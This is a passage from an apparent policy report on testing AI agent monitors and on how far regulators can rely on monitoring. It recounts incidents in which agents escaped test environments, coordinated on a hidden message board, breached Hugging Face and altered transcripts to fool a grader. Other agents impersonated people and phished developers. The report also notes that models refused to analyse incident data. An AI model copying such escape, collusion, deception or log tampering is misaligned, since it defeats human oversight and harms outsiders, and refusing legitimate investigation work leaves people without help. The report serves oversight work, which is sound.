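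The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but synthetic cases often aren't. Testers may write five scenarios and ask a language model for ten versions of each. If the monitor always catches all versions of a scenario or none, the test effectively contains five cases, and a perfect score supports a detection rate of only about 55%. A company should report how many different scenarios it used as well as how many transcripts.

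Running the same case several times shows how consistent the result is. In a government exercise on testing AI agents, published in 2026, agents made ten attempts at each of a set of cybersecurity tasks. On one benchmark, an agent succeeded in only some of its attempts on 45 of the 79 tasks. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over roughly the first five attempts and then levelled off. If monitors vary in a similar way, testers should run each case a few times and spend the rest of the budget on new scenarios.

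An average can also hide a complete failure. A monitor that catches 45 of 50 cases scores 90%, but the five it misses might be the only cases in which an agent sabotaged safety research. Testers should report each type of harm separately, although there may then be too few cases of each type to estimate a detection rate precisely. If the monitor misses all five sabotage cases, its true detection rate for sabotage could still be as high as 45%.

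The confidence limit applies only to cases like those in the test, however large the test is. Testing a monitor on fifty cases of password theft provides almost no evidence about whether it would notice an agent quietly weakening a safety test.

### Whether the cases resemble real misbehaviour

The evidence that synthetic cases are useful is moderately encouraging. Research by a fellow of MATS, a programme that connects new AI alignment researchers with mentors, found that monitors selected only on synthetic data could still detect scheming in more realistic environments. But trying a range of simple instructions for the monitor worked as well as more elaborate optimisation, and further tuning led to overfitting, meaning the monitor adapted to peculiarities of the test data. A company that keeps adjusting its monitor until it catches every test case may therefore raise its score without improving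 the monitor. It should withhold some test cases from the people who design the monitor.

A monitor may also react to signs that a transcript is synthetic. Real sessions contain dead ends, irrelevant files and half-finished requests, while an invented one may go straight to the harmful act. Testers can check for this problem by including harmless versions of the synthetic transcripts. If the monitor flags these much more often than harmless real sessions, it is probably reacting to the artificial style.

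Tests with live agents can overstate how well monitoring works if the agents do not know they are being monitored. Another project by MATS fellows found that monitors caught unaware agents much more easily than aware ones. Deployed agents may well know about monitoring, since companies publish descriptions of it and models learn from public text. Testers should test both aware and unaware agents and give more weight to the results from aware ones.

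Past incidents are a more realistic source of test cases. When OpenAI built a new monitor for its long-running model, it recreated a small set of the internal settings in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, some of the original incidents may not have recurred, because the recreated settings are imperfect copies and the model may not misbehave the same way twice.

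The severity ratings also need care. In one of the cases that OpenAI rated low, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. If the rating reflected that lucky outcome, it would be fairer to rate the case by what the action could have done, because the same miss could be much more serious next time.

In the government exercise, agents that recognised a test sometimes behaved worse than they would in real use, although the usual fear is that they will behave better. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, did so and added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, at least two of one agent's sessions and five of the other's contained signs that the agent knew it was in a simulation. Such an agent might refuse the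 same request if it thought the consequences were real, so the test could overstate the danger from the agent. The test could also be too easy for the monitor, because an agent that thinks nothing is at stake has no reason to hide what it is doing.

In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI discusses models' awareness of tests and whether results carry over to real use. Transcripts written in advance avoid part of the problem because there is no running agent to notice the test. But they can't show what a real agent would have tried, so a company also needs tests with live agents.

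### Tests that go out of date

Test cases that are realistic now may become unrealistic as AI systems change. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when their environment blocked them. Its long-running model kept trying, and in one evaluation it spent an hour finding a way to post its results on a public website, which the company had tried to prevent. Test cases modelled on the earlier agents would mostly contain one suspicious action followed by a message to the user. A monitor could catch all of these and still miss an attempt made up of many steps that each look acceptable.

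OpenAI turns new incidents into tests, which keeps the tests current, but these tests cover only the kinds of incidents the company has found. Testers still have to invent cases that nobody has seen, especially for harm so severe that waiting for the first incident would be reckless.

A monitor's score should be reported with its date and the versions of the agent and monitor it applies to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions separately for each risk level and monitor version, and recalibrating after any major change to the agents, their tools, the scoring instructions or the workload. Companies that release a new model every few weeks would have to do this almost continuously. They could reduce the work by running a small fixed set of cases after every change, so that results are comparable over time, and a larger set of new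 cases less often.

### How often AI judges agree with people

Many testers use a language model to judge what happened in each test session. This task closely resembles monitoring, so monitors may make similar mistakes to AI judges.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people in English and eight other languages. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part, along with the European Commission. Their staff translated 156 tasks, many of them adapted from public benchmarks, into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tasks tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The user asked for something harmful in some tasks, while in others the request was innocent but a file contained malicious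 instructions or the agent had to notice a risk for itself.

Two agents attempted the tasks with simulated tools. Two other models, a large commercial one and a smaller one with published weights, then read each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer, and judged whether it had behaved safely. The smaller model's developer says that it supports only English. Human annotators judged the same sessions, with the AI verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing them.

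The large model disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The annotators passed roughly 35% of the sessions overall, so marking every session as a fail without reading it would have led to disagreement about 35% of the time, and the models did no better than that in their worst languages.

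Some disagreements were about whether the task was harmful. In one, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges treated the request as harmless. Others were about partial compliance. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted this as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished. Judges also contradicted themselves. One noted that the agent had started the task, then classified the result as an outright refusal.

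The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, so a monitor that judged the same way would miss harm. In Mandarin Chinese, both AI judges were stricter than people, which would cause more false alarms in a monitor. A company that sets one alarm threshold from English data could therefore get too few flags in one language and too many in another.

Seah and colleagues are cautious about the exact figures. A difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, and each agent attempted each task once per language. Translation errors sometimes broke the simulated tools. The annotators sometimes disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Different institutes annotated different languages, so some of the variation between languages may come from the annotators. The exercise also left out cases that the annotators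 could not classify, which probably made agreement look higher.

These results show that a test in English is weak evidence about a monitor's performance in other languages. The percentages are not estimates of a monitor's error rates, because about two-thirds of the sessions in the exercise were failures, whereas harmful sessions are rare in real use, and because a disagreement rate counts missed harm and false alarms together.

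A regulator in Kenya or India should ask for results in the languages people there use. If a company has none, the regulator could have fluent speakers write and label a few hundred local cases, including harmless ones, and ask the company to run them through its pipeline. Machine-translating an English test would be cheaper, but Seah and colleagues found that the translations needed human review, and a translated test would still miss frauds that exist only locally. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise, including phishing and impersonation. At least two people should label each case independently, because the regulator cannot count a monitor's answer as wrong if the annotators disagree on the right one.

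## From alert to response: two incidents from July 2026

Planted test cases can show how often an alert reaches someone who escalates it. In two real incidents in July 2026, alerts reached people, and the outcome depended on whether those people understood what had happened and could stop it. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, agents that AISI was testing tried to trick software developers who were not involved in the test.

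### The warnings at OpenAI

Most of the OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks that require a model to exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some are probably impossible. In both training and testing, agents that were stuck looked for shortcuts. They began to leave messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software.

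OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several signals that people noticed before the company stopped the evaluation:

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used the message board, and there was forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | Something was scanning the research network for open connections | A security monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
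| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and agents had administrator control of it | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Hugging Face | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to Artifactory behaved unusually | The security monitoring tool | Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

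The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to prevent the intrusion. The tool worked, and responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The responders' findings showed that agents were working together and reaching systems outside their test environments, which no ExploitGym task called for. The staff may still have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. Stopping would also obviously have meant lost results, while the danger of continuing was less clear.

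On 5 July, responders investigating the failure of Artifactory found unauthorised accounts and other signs of a serious compromise. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. This was competent security work, but it did not change the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI writes that when evaluations resumed, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

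OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This explanation is reasonable for 5 July, when a security team could easily have seen only a flaw to fix. It is less convincing for 27 June, when responders had already noticed the communication between agents.

### The intrusion and the delay in finding it

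Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and set up a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

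OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Agents triggered the alert on 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own systems. This activity was not part of the earlier intrusion, so the alert did not concern Hugging Face either. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. By then, each company had held part of the evidence for several days, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

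The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion. In the five and a half hours between that alert and the first attempts to stop the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

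The response came five and a half hours after the last alert, 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and about 54 days after the internal team's first observation. A company that reports its average response time should say which signal it counts from, because otherwise it can leave out the warnings it failed to act on.

### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It gives several kinds of evidence for this, some stronger than others.

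OpenAI's product classifiers, which block dangerous requests, flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses in tests. Wijk and colleagues think these classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though their investigation did not cover them. OpenAI turns the classifiers off for this evaluation because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so they would presumably also flag agents that did exactly what OpenAI asked.

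OpenAI also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with its coding product's instructions and software. This is encouraging evidence about prevention, but it does not show that a monitor would detect an agent that misbehaved anyway.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect, on recorded sessions from the incident. The reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible because the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the evaluation's automated grader.

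These judgements are weaker evidence than a test carried out in advance. OpenAI says hindsight helped it make its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. If its new monitor benefited in the same way, a good result on the original incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for agents that were hacking only what they were supposed to hack. Tens of thousands of agents were running, so even a low rate could have buried the important alert among false ones. A recorded session also cannot show whether a live agent would try something else after the reviewer blocked its first attempt.

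Even after a correct flag, staff would still have had to make the right decision. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert and a largely accurate diagnosis, but the evaluation continued. A better test would mix new cases of misbehaviour with permitted hacking and record whether staff stopped the run.

### A faster shutdown at AISI

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert.

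AISI's alert, like OpenAI's, came from general security monitoring and not from a system built to watch AI agents. AISI responded faster partly because people who understood the evaluation looked at the alert immediately and the institute was prepared to stop everything. Its decision was also easier, because the evaluation had only 122 runs and the first thing the reviewers found was an attempt to harm an outsider.

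The one-hour figure leaves out the time before the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, up to three days earlier. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) describes, covers 34.5 hours of activity in the most serious run. It shows that while the agent was still active, a member of the public warned that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this and posed as another person on a second account to support its denial. The project's maintainer refused the change. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

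### What the review of all 122 runs added

The alert led AISI to one run, but when staff reviewed all 122 runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents invented identities, emailed developers and hid instructions where other AI coding tools might follow them. Some also found accounts and instructions that agents in other runs had left behind. Had staff reviewed only the flagged run, they would have missed this cooperation.

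The review combined automated scanning with expert analysis and covered more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. AISI also began scanning about 40,000 older samples for similar behaviour.

The same kind of search uncovered Anthropic's July incidents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 cyber-evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which models had compromised the systems of real organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic looked for these cases because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, which suggests that sharing incident details can be as useful as a better monitor.

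### Why real-time monitoring was hard

AISI had no monitor that could block an agent's actions during the evaluation. Building one would have been difficult because the agents were assigned to carry out attacks. An agent might use the same command to probe a simulated computer, which was allowed, and a real one, which was not. A monitor that flagged every attack would have flagged most of the legitimate work.

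A list of permitted targets would normally help to separate the two. But AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so some contact with outside websites was legitimate. It had also not told them to avoid targeting people or to limit their internet use, so a monitor would have had no written rule to apply. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope.

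The agent's understanding would not have settled the matter. AISI cannot yet say when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In Anthropic's incidents, too, models at first treated real systems as part of the exercise.

A monitor could have recognised some of the behaviour more easily, such as emailing a stranger under a false name. Hardly any legitimate step in this evaluation required an agent to do that, so a monitor could have flagged it with few false alarms. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to control network access more closely. Tighter network control should make monitoring easier, because if an agent may contact only a short list of addresses, any attempt to reach another one is suspicious whatever its purpose.

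### Records that agents had altered

After an incident, investigators depend on the same kind of records that monitors read. In the OpenAI case, some of these records were false. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96, or about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show one command while the system ran another. In one, the recorded command should have printed one word, but the output was another, which the agent had chosen as a test.

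All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some examples they already knew about. They also could not rule out subtler alterations. The agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents also left their written reasoning unaltered, even though it described what they were doing. Agents that wanted to mislead a human investigator might be more careful.

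OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. The two could be consistent if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. In that case, future investigators should ask for both records and compare them.

Other records were incomplete. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that such changes materially affected the evidence, but they could not rule this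 out.

AISI had a different problem because it was working from a smaller model's summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. AISI took the refusal as a sign that the underlying reasoning was deceptive. This inference is sensible, but the original reasoning would have been better evidence.

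### Investigators who relied on AI

Wijk and colleagues had too much evidence to read unaided in the time available. At the reading speed assumed earlier, one person would have needed decades to read the OpenAI transcripts. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and checked selected passages themselves.

The investigators judged these AI reviewers to be significantly less reliable than human researchers. One reviewer missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators expect that they did not catch every error.

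The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

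The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Using a different developer's model for part of the work would have reduced this concern. A joint paper from NIST, AISI and other evaluators recommends designing and validating such review tools in repeated rounds. This takes time, so a company should do it before an incident.

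Safety filters can also obstruct an investigation. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. The paper treats the details as preliminary, but cites the company's account that leading models refused to analyse the material, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The METR and Redwood investigators had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters. Companies that may need to investigate an attack should arrange this kind of access in advance.

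### What a response procedure needs

A company should name one person on each shift, and a deputy, with clear authority to stop the system without first getting approval from the team whose work would stop. OpenAI has promised to clarify who makes such decisions and to specify which teams must take part in a response. A list of teams is not enough, because each team may assume that another will decide. The named person also needs tools that can stop the system. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a version of the model family on 29 July, ten days after the final alert, and is now building a way to halt every run of a given type.

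Time limits can keep a case from stalling while people debate it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. If the teams it contacts about a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default. The rule is sensible for evaluations, where a pause mostly causes a delay, but applying it to every alert from customer traffic would be too disruptive.

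The rule might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but only if it covered alerts from security tools as well as from the new chain-of-thought monitors, and only if staff did not assume that any alert was false when the agent was taking part in a hacking test. The procedure should record when each person learned of the problem, since some legal reporting deadlines start at that moment.

Related alerts need to be recorded together. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both involved Artifactory. If responders had opened a single case for them, whoever decided to resume the evaluations could have read about the message board. Under a simple rule, a second alert about the same system, model or evaluation would go to a more senior person, together with the record of the first. The case should also include relevant outside reports. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked as a customer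 whether its data was safe. If the two companies had compared technical evidence that day, they might have found the connection before the agents attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

Finally, to make sure the records survive an incident, a company should copy the agents' commands, network traffic and reasoning, with accurate timestamps, to storage the agents cannot reach, and preserve the copies as soon as an alert looks serious. It should be ready to share the sensitive parts with investigators in confidence, because public sources rarely contain them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases, which depend on voluntary reports, usually leave out an agent's chain of thought. Staff should also write down their reasons for letting a system continue. Without the reasons behind the advice of 27 June, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff lacked information,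 misjudged it or had no authority to act on it.

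## Deciding how far a regulator can rely on monitoring

A regulator usually has to judge a company's monitoring without a known incident to learn from. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor examined a year of agent sessions and found no agent leaking confidential data outside the company. The developer then asks the regulator to inspect it once a year instead of four times.

How far a regulator can rely on monitoring depends on what it would do with the results. It could use them to find leads for inspectors, treat them as one piece of evidence among several, let them replace a check that a person now makes, or attach automatic legal consequences to them. For each successive use, the regulator needs stronger evidence that the monitoring is reliable, because a mistake can do more damage before anyone notices it. These four uses are an informal framework, not an established legal scheme.

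### Four uses of the same results

An inspector uses a lead only to decide where to look, and a false one wastes some of the inspector's time. A monitor is good enough for this if the cases it flags are much more likely to be harmful than cases picked at random. With the lenient threshold in the earlier example, only about one flagged transcript in 1,100 was harmful. But only one in 100,000 of all transcripts was harmful, so a flagged transcript was about 90 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. These flags could help an inspector decide what to read, even though almost all of them were false.

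When a developer's monitor finds nothing, the developer has no leads to give the regulator. The regulator could still ask for the flags that staff dismissed and the sessions that scored just below the threshold for flagging, and continue some random checks.

The regulator needs to know how often the monitoring pipeline misses harm before treating its results as evidence. If the pipeline catches a share p of cases and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches none of n cases is (1 − p)^n. The pipeline in the earlier example caught 48% of harmful sessions. It would miss a single leak 52% of the time, three out of three leaks 14% of the time, and ten out of ten about once in 700 times. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against frequent leaks but weak evidence against a single one.

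If the regulator initially thought there was a 10% chance of one leak and a 90% chance of none, the clean record would lower the chance of a leak to about 5.5%. If the agent hid its actions so well that the pipeline would catch only 2% of such leaks, the chance would fall only to 9.8%. The regulator would probably learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the cloud provider's records of outgoing traffic.

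If monitoring replaces an inspection, a mistake can go uncorrected for months before anyone looks again. The regulator has to ask whether the monitor would find what inspections find now. An inspector might discover that one team runs its agents on unlogged machines, or that the night staff have no authority to stop a run. A monitor that reads transcripts can't detect either problem, so a developer that demonstrates a high detection rate has shown at most that inspectors could spend less time reading transcripts.

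An automatic consequence takes effect before anyone has weighed the monitoring result. It makes sense only for precisely defined events that the monitor identifies with very few errors, and only if there is a quick way to appeal. How easily the consequence can be reversed also matters. Mistakenly pausing one agent for an hour does little harm. But if a regulator automatically reduced inspections after a year without a confirmed leak, a company with a broken monitor would qualify as easily as one with safe agents, and the regulator would have fewer chances to discover the fault.

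Facts about the monitor itself make better triggers. For example, the law could require a company to notify the regulator whenever monitoring coverage of its training runs stays below an agreed level for a day. Software can measure coverage fairly accurately for the runs it has on record, and an unnecessary notification does little harm.

### The comparison with human inspectors

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people miss a lot too. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity of the AI systems they monitor. The regulator should therefore compare what automated monitors catch with what people would catch at the same cost, rather than expect monitors to catch everything.

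The reply is right about reading transcripts. In the earlier example, agents produced a million transcripts a day, of which 10 were harmful. Inspectors who visited four times a year and read 500 random transcripts per visit would have about a 2% chance of seeing even one harmful transcript all year. A pipeline that caught 48% of harmful transcripts would find about 1,750 of the year's 3,650. At 15 minutes a transcript, the inspectors' reading would take about 500 hours. They would learn much more by spending that time planting test cases and tracing what happened to them.

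Human reviewers also make mistakes, but different people tend to make different ones, so one reviewer may notice what another missed. A monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. It could catch 48% of all harmful sessions but none of those involving sabotage, and anyone who discovered that gap could exploit it repeatedly. The regulator should therefore compare people and monitors separately for each kind of harm. The fact that people make mistakes too is a good argument for moving inspectors from reading transcripts to testing the pipeline, but a much weaker one for sending fewer inspectors.

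### Where approved tools could count as evidence

O'Keefe and Frazier propose rewards for companies that use approved compliance tools. These rewards make most sense for events that are frequent, well defined and easy to check. One example is a rule that an agent must get a person's approval before it deletes customer data. Agents might delete data thousands of times a day, and the log records whether approval came first. An inspector can check 300 random deletions and, if all of them had approval, conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% break the rule. Customers would also notice some mistaken deletions without the tool, because their data would be missing. A company whose tool passes such checks has a good case for fewer inspections of its deletions, or for a presumption that it complied.

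Judging a monitoring tool by its results works badly for harm that is rare, severe or concealed, such as an agent copying a model's weights or quietly sabotaging safety research. Regulators would have too few real cases to measure the tool's errors, and planted cases might not resemble what a real agent would try. Nobody yet has a good way to show that a tool achieves the intended safety results for these harms in real use.

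O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to a firm that misled the tool. But an AI agent could mislead the tool without anyone at the firm knowing, and the firm might then keep its protection. A rule could close this gap by withdrawing protection whenever the tool was misled, but penalizing only firms that were at fault.

A presumption of compliance can also be hard to rebut, because the developer holds most of the records that a regulator or injured person would need. Only developers that preserve those records and give access to them should benefit from the presumption.

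O'Keefe and Frazier would like several vendors to compete, so that approved tools stay affordable. Developers might then choose the most lenient tool. To discourage this, the regulator could run every vendor's tool on the same hidden test cases and publish the results.

### Who chooses the monitor and reports the results

A developer that wants fewer inspections has probably chosen the monitor, set its threshold, defined what counts as a leak and decided what to tell the regulator. Each of these choices can make the developer's record look cleaner without changing what its agents do. Participants in NIST's workshops questioned whether anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring. They also told Rao and colleagues that companies lack incentives to report incidents, and that some have reason to withhold information that would be useful to society but make them look bad.

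Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. If the regulator rewards a low number of confirmed cases, a developer can lower the number by raising its alarm threshold. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold cut the harmful transcripts caught from 9 a day to 6, so the developer's record would have improved by a third with no change in its agents' behavior. Rewarding developers for catching planted cases gives them a better incentive, if they don't write the cases themselves.

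Companies can also cheat on the test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had designed software to recognise an emissions test and change how the car performed during it. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI adds another danger, because a model can learn to do well under test conditions without anyone telling it to. They recommend periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a measure expires unless someone shows that it still works. They also recommend watching for scores that improve while real outcomes do not. This advice is sensible for common harms, but rare harms may produce too few outcomes to compare with the scores.

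Outside assessors help only if the terms of access protect their independence. In METR's early 2026 pilot with four AI companies, the companies could not veto the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the pilot without any public notice until it had approved the release of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether another company took part and withdrew.

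The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and which redactions it resisted. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

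METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it hid a serious finding. But a regulator should not grant legal benefits based on an assessment that the company could have kept from the public. METR itself wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes making outside oversight compulsory. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes. Each company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could require regular automated samples of the company's records. At the time, Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield's affiliations included OpenAI.

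The arrangement would end silent exits, but companies could choose among competing regulators and would presumably prefer a lenient one. Governments could detect excessive leniency where they can measure the outcome, such as how often fraudulent transactions occur. But if the desired outcome is that no AI agent escapes human control, a lenient regulator might have a perfect record for years.

### Emissions monitoring as a model

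Monitoring results already have direct legal force under Part 75, a US rule on power plant emissions. In the Acid Rain Program, a power plant must hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. If it has too few at the end of the year, its owner automatically owes a penalty and must give up future allowances. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains how the agency makes the measurements reliable enough for this use.

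The plant must test its instruments and have them certified. It then checks their calibration daily and compares their readings with those from a separate reference method once or twice a year. If an instrument fails a required test, the plant cannot use its data until the problem is fixed. The plant must also recertify the system after a significant change, such as replacing an analyser. EPA (2023) requires calibration gases to come from suppliers that undergo periodic audits. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) still has sections on backup monitors, accuracy and recertification.

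A plant generally needs an accuracy audit once a year instead of twice if its instrument's readings differ from the reference by 7.5% or less. It qualifies by showing that the instrument is accurate, not by reporting low emissions. A regulator could similarly inspect the AI developer's pipeline less often if the pipeline catches the regulator's planted cases, but not on the basis of a clean record alone.

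AI monitoring differs from emissions monitoring in several ways. A tester can check an emissions monitor with a gas of known concentration, but there is no equally certain sample of deceptive or unauthorised behaviour, and reviewers may disagree about what they see. Unlike sulphur dioxide, an AI agent might behave differently when it is monitored. Random errors in emissions readings partly cancel out over a year, but a false alarm does not make up for a missed theft of model weights. A chimney is also fixed in one place, while a developer runs its models in many places and may replace them every few months.

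AI regulators could therefore copy much of the way the EPA checks instruments. They should be far more reluctant to copy the automatic penalties.

### Bank reporting as a warning

US banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and any cash transaction above $10,000, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) reports that banks and other financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports, or about 12,870 a day, and 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024.

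The reports appear to be a useful source of leads. Over two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a related filing. According to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, the main subjects of nearly 80% of investigations had links to suspicious activity reports. However, a related filing did not necessarily start the case. These percentages also don't show how often a report leads to a case, which could be rare even if almost every investigation drew on a report.

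Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, according to the GAO finding cited in RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). A bank can apply the $10,000 rule almost without error, so even when an event is easy to detect, hardly anyone may read the resulting reports.

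Banks also get little help in telling useful reports from false alarms. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot tell banks. FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that Congress had called for more routine feedback when it reformed the law. Anthony (2026), a Cato Institute critic of the reporting system, says FinCEN still does not share all the data needed to evaluate it.

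Banks have an incentive to report when in doubt, because a bank that misses a crime may face a large penalty, while an unnecessary report costs it comparatively little. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a law firm's summary of FinCEN's report for fiscal year 2025, lists over $1.3 billion in civil penalties and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Caution also affects how banks document decisions not to file. FinCEN clarified in October 2025 that banks need not document these decisions, a change that the trade publication PYMNTS says ends a culture of "defensive documentation".

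An AI law that punished every missed incident but never a useless report would probably lead to a similar excess of reports. The number of reports would also depend on the reporting threshold. A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO found that doubling both dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

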